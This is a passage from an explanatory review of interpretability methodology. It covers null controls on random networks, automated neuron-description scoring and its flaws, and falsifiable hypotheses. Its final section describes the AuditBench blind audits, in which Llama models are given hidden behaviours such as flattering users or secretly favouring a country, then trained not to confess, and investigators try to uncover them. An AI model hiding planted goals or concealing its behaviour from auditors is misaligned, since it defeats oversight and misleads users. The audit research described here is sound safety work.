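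Some descriptions went beyond what the examples supported. For a feature from a fully randomised model, the three examples in the paper all contain "Stark", in the names of a town (Starkville), a company (Stark Raving Solutions) and a film character (Tony Stark). Llama described the feature as "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A person could easily make the same kind of mistake, since it is tempting to look for a concept behind three examples.

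Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, so a feature that is active on only one token scores 0. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it tended to be lower and didn't rise. Some features of the trained models also had both high entropy and accurate descriptions, which suggests that they respond to a meaning shared by many words.

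The experiment therefore shows that a high average score can't establish that the features came from training. Heap and colleagues say it doesn't show that autoencoders fail on trained models. They tested only one family of models, but anyone can run the same check on another.

### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scanner takes measurements at many places, and some will look significant by chance unless the analysis corrects for the number of tests.

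*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and needs the same kind of check, which is to run the whole analysis on a system that contains nothing to find and see whether an explanation still comes out. In the paper's simplest example, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several summaries of its activations had correlations with review sentiment that were significant at the 5% level, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but it doesn't help when an effect is large and a random network produces it too.

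The paper's remedy is a *null control* with a significance test. The researcher computes a score $T$ for the real network, such as a probe's accuracy, repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least } T}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 randomised networks match the real one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty randomised networks are enough to get $p$ below 0.05 if none of them matches, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

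The test changed the conclusions of three probing experiments, each with 100 randomised networks.

| What the probe predicted | Against guessing | Against randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer clearly better | No layer distinguishable |
| Part of speech, from BERT | Better in most or all layers | Only the middle layers better |
| Location of named places, from a small Pythia model | Much better, even from the embeddings alone | Slightly better, and clearly so by the last layers |

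The first row doesn't mean that BERT has no representation of sentiment. A random network still preserves information about which words were in the text, and words like "awful" and "wonderful" reveal a lot about sentiment. In the third row, the embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The comparison separates what the layers have learned to compute from what was already available in the input.

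Other null controls, such as control tasks, randomised weights and shuffled ablations, each guard against a different mistake, so the investigator has to choose one. Rotating the activations keeps all their information but mixes the neurons, so it tests whether a claim depends on individual neurons. Because a biased investigator could pick an easy null, the paper says researchers must report which one they used.

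An explanation that beats a null control may still be one of several that fit. The paper gives a small example in which two internal values, $A$ and $B$, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The explanations "only $A$ matters", "only $B$ matters" and "both matter" all predict the ordinary outputs perfectly. Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which refutes "only $B$ matters", and the same test on $B$ refutes "only $A$ matters". The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit until someone runs tests like these. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. That is reasonable as long as the resulting labels aren't later quoted as findings.

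### Finding structure before naming it

A fixed list of concepts, like Network Dissection's, builds the investigator's expectations into the result. With sparse autoencoders, investigators instead find the structure first and name it afterwards. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describe a similar shift in labelling, from lists of concepts to descriptions that a language model writes freely. They note that a fixed list may miss representations that people wouldn't think of.

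Some evidence suggests that this order helps. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), descriptions of autoencoder features predicted activations better than descriptions of the baseline directions. The advantage was largest in the early layers, and it persisted when the test used random text instead of the text that activated a feature most. But all scores were much lower on random text, so descriptions based on the strongest examples don't cover everything a feature responds to.

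The investigator still chooses the size of the autoencoder's dictionary and how many features may be active at once, and the features vary with the autoencoder's random starting weights. People can also name features found in networks with random weights. Finding features before naming them therefore limits the investigator's choice of concepts but not of names.

### Scoring a description by what it predicts

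A name can be tested. If a description is accurate, someone who has read only the description should be able to predict when the neuron will activate on new text. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI turned this into an automatic procedure in 2023 and applied it to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 reads pieces of text that activate the neuron strongly and writes a description of what they have in common.
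2. GPT-4 receives only this description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose a neuron has the activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4 on five words, where the third word is a city and the fifth is a date. The description "city names" leads to the predictions 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is

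$$r = \frac{56}{\sqrt{51.2 \times 80}} = 0.875,$$

which is a high score for a description that leaves out the dates. If the test text had contained many dates and few cities, the score would have been much lower. The choice of text therefore still matters, even when no person writes or judges the description.

According to Feldhus and Kopf, the descriptions of only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. Although the descriptions did poorly, the result is encouraging for the scoring method because it rejected most of them, including many that probably sounded plausible.

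Predicting a value for every token is expensive, so later systems use easier tasks. In *detection*, a language model reads the description and decides whether a piece of text contains anything that fits it. In *fuzzing*, which Heap and colleagues used, the model decides whether marked words in the text fit the description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that using detection and cheaper open models cuts the cost about 150-fold. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the score from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders. This score is the share of pieces of text that the judging model classifies correctly.

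*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows that such scores can differ between networks. It compares ordinary transformers with one in which only a few neurons can be active at a time. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini described the texts that most activated the neuron, then used the description to predict which of 20 unseen texts activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same prediction error, and 56.5% for a smaller ordinary model. The paper cites earlier work that found these scores agree closely with human judgements.

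A high score still concerns only when the neuron is active, not whether the output depends on it.

### High scores without reading the description

The scoring tests can themselves be flawed. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that describes features from many models. Each text that activates a feature is 17 tokens long and cut around the strongest activation. For 500 random features of GPT-2 small, the strongest activation was on the middle token in 91.3% of these texts. The marks in these texts almost always included that token, while the marks in the other texts almost never did.

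A test-taker could therefore answer "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the description. Chen measured this rule's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on texts that activate the feature and its accuracy on texts that don't. The rule scored 0.979, and a rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969. The language models that had taken the stored tests scored 0.838.

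Neuronpedia doesn't store which words were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the website's code. If the marks in the inactive texts had been placed at random, the middle-token rule would have scored 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer have been statistically clear. The counting rule doesn't depend on where those marks fall, so it is more reliable evidence that the tests give answers away.

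OpenAI's tests from 2023 had a similar flaw, because each neuron's list of texts began with the ones that activated it most. A rule that predicted activity in the first five texts and none in the others had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which gave it an advantage, but the rule did not use the words in the texts.

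A flawed test doesn't prove that the language models exploited the flaw. The middle-token rule gave the wrong answer in only 16 cases per model, and the models rarely followed it in those cases. A test that Chen planned in advance did not show that the flaw changed which features ranked highest. The danger is greater for scorers trained on such data. A small model trained on the stored texts lost 63% of its score when tested on ordinary text, and the same model trained without descriptions reached 83% of its usual score on unseen stored texts.

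The most convincing control shuffles the descriptions so that each feature gets the wrong one. On ordinary text cut at random places, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions of 49 features and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. The scores with real descriptions are modest, but the difference must come from what the descriptions say. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score a rule can get without using the description.

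### The automated interpreter's own bias

When a language model does the interpreting, its expectations replace those of the human interpreter. Feldhus and Kopf point out that the model judging the descriptions is also a network nobody understands, so a high score could reflect a good description or the judge's own skill at finding patterns. They also report that the descriptions change with the prompt and with the model that writes them, and are often too general. In the "Stark" example, the label "authority" came from a model finding a concept where there was only a string of letters.

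Using the same model to write and judge descriptions makes this worse. Suppose a model tends to call any formal writing "legal language". It will use that description for a neuron that responds to formal writing, then count formal texts as legal when it judges the description. The description gets a high score, but a person who reads it will expect contracts and court rulings.

An interpreter's bias usually lowers its score, because the score depends on activations that the interpreter can't influence. Scoring therefore catches most mistakes, but not the legal-language one, because the writer and the judge agree and the activations fit their shared reading. A different judge might catch it, but models trained on similar text may share the same habits, so it also seems worth having people check a sample of the descriptions.

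Another reply is that an automated interpreter's bias is easier to measure than a person's. A researcher can run the same model thousands of times on random networks or with shuffled descriptions without one run affecting the next, whereas a person who has labelled neurons for a week can't forget the first labels. The standard set by human interpreters is also easy to meet, since the annotators for BERT disagreed about many of the random sets. These replies justify using automated interpreters with controls, but the investigator still influences the results by writing the prompt and picking the texts that the model reads.

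### Stating the hypothesis first

Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field's main weakness is its lack of hypotheses that evidence could refute. They think pictures make this worse, because a striking image makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate. They compare viewing visualisations to taking a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already had in mind. They also retell the example of a neuron that responds to images of random noise. A search for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise.

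Their remedy is to say beforehand which result would support a claim and which would count against it. "Neuron 221 responds to song titles" is hard to refute, since anyone can dismiss a counterexample as noise. A better version is "In 1,000 sentences from novels, the 50 that mention songs will have a higher average activation than the others, and if they don't, the label is wrong." This fixes the dataset, the metric and the stopping point before the results can influence them. A researcher who needs to check results as they come in can use intervals that allow for repeated checking, as Asiaee did.

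Testable predictions can limit the interpreter's bias, as work on saliency maps shows. For years, people judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. The weight-randomisation test instead checks whether a map changes when the network's weights are randomised, as it should if the map depends on what the network has learned. Another prediction was that people should be able to anticipate a network's answers better after seeing its maps. According to Leavitt and Morcos, one experiment found no improvement and another found only a weak one.

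Planning a test in advance also makes it easier to publish a disappointing result. Chen's planned test didn't show that the flaw in the scoring data changed the ranking of features, and the paper reports this alongside its more dramatic results. The reader who tested a Jacobian lens on Qwen2.5-7B reported that it had missed the margin he had set. These two cases don't show how many false claims the practice prevents.

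Interventions make it easier to state a hypothesis that could fail, because the hypothesis can predict a specific change. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) revisits Leavitt and Morcos's standard and finds that causal methods come closer to it, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. It argues that these methods still lack the stable unit to act on, predictable effect and clear criteria for success that a strong test needs. Claims based on recordings, like the one about songs in novels, can be just as easy to refute, as long as they are about when a neuron is active and not about what it causes.

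### Blind audits

The hardest test for an interpreter is a *blind audit*, in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues brought this format to language models in 2025, with teams of investigators. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger version with 56 models and an automated investigator.

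Each model is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The investigator was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and then it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model decided whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

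| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the answer already written | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

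The three best tools change only the text that goes into the model. They used a varied set of prompts written by an assistant model. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The tools that read the model's activations did worse. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. Activation oracles, which describe activations in words, beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Averaged over five tools that used the model's internals, including two that steered the activations, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. It stayed about the same on models trained on conversations.

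Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence in a separate test and still fail to help the investigator. Sometimes the investigator didn't use the tool enough. At other times it couldn't separate useful signals from noise, or it didn't turn the evidence it had into the right hypothesis. The last two are failures of interpretation, and scoring the tool alone would not have revealed them.

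A blind audit limits bias because the investigators can't steer towards an answer they don't know, and a wrong answer counts against them. Choices made in building the tools can still introduce bias. The autoencoder tool showed investigators only the places in the text where a language model had judged that the active features shared a theme, which could hide a behaviour that didn't look coherent. The researchers also used six of the 14 behaviours to develop their tools, so the results for those six may overstate how well the tools work.

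With ten guesses, an investigator could also be right by luck, for example by always listing common faults such as flattery. Comparing its guesses for one model with the behaviour hidden in another would show how often this happens. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. The best tool found up to 86.6% of the behaviours planted with documents, but helped much less with those planted with conversations.

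Finally, the investigators in these audits know that there is something to find. Someone auditing a real model doesn't, and may be inclined to see a hidden motive in an ordinary answer. Including models with nothing planted, as a null control for the investigator, would measure this tendency.
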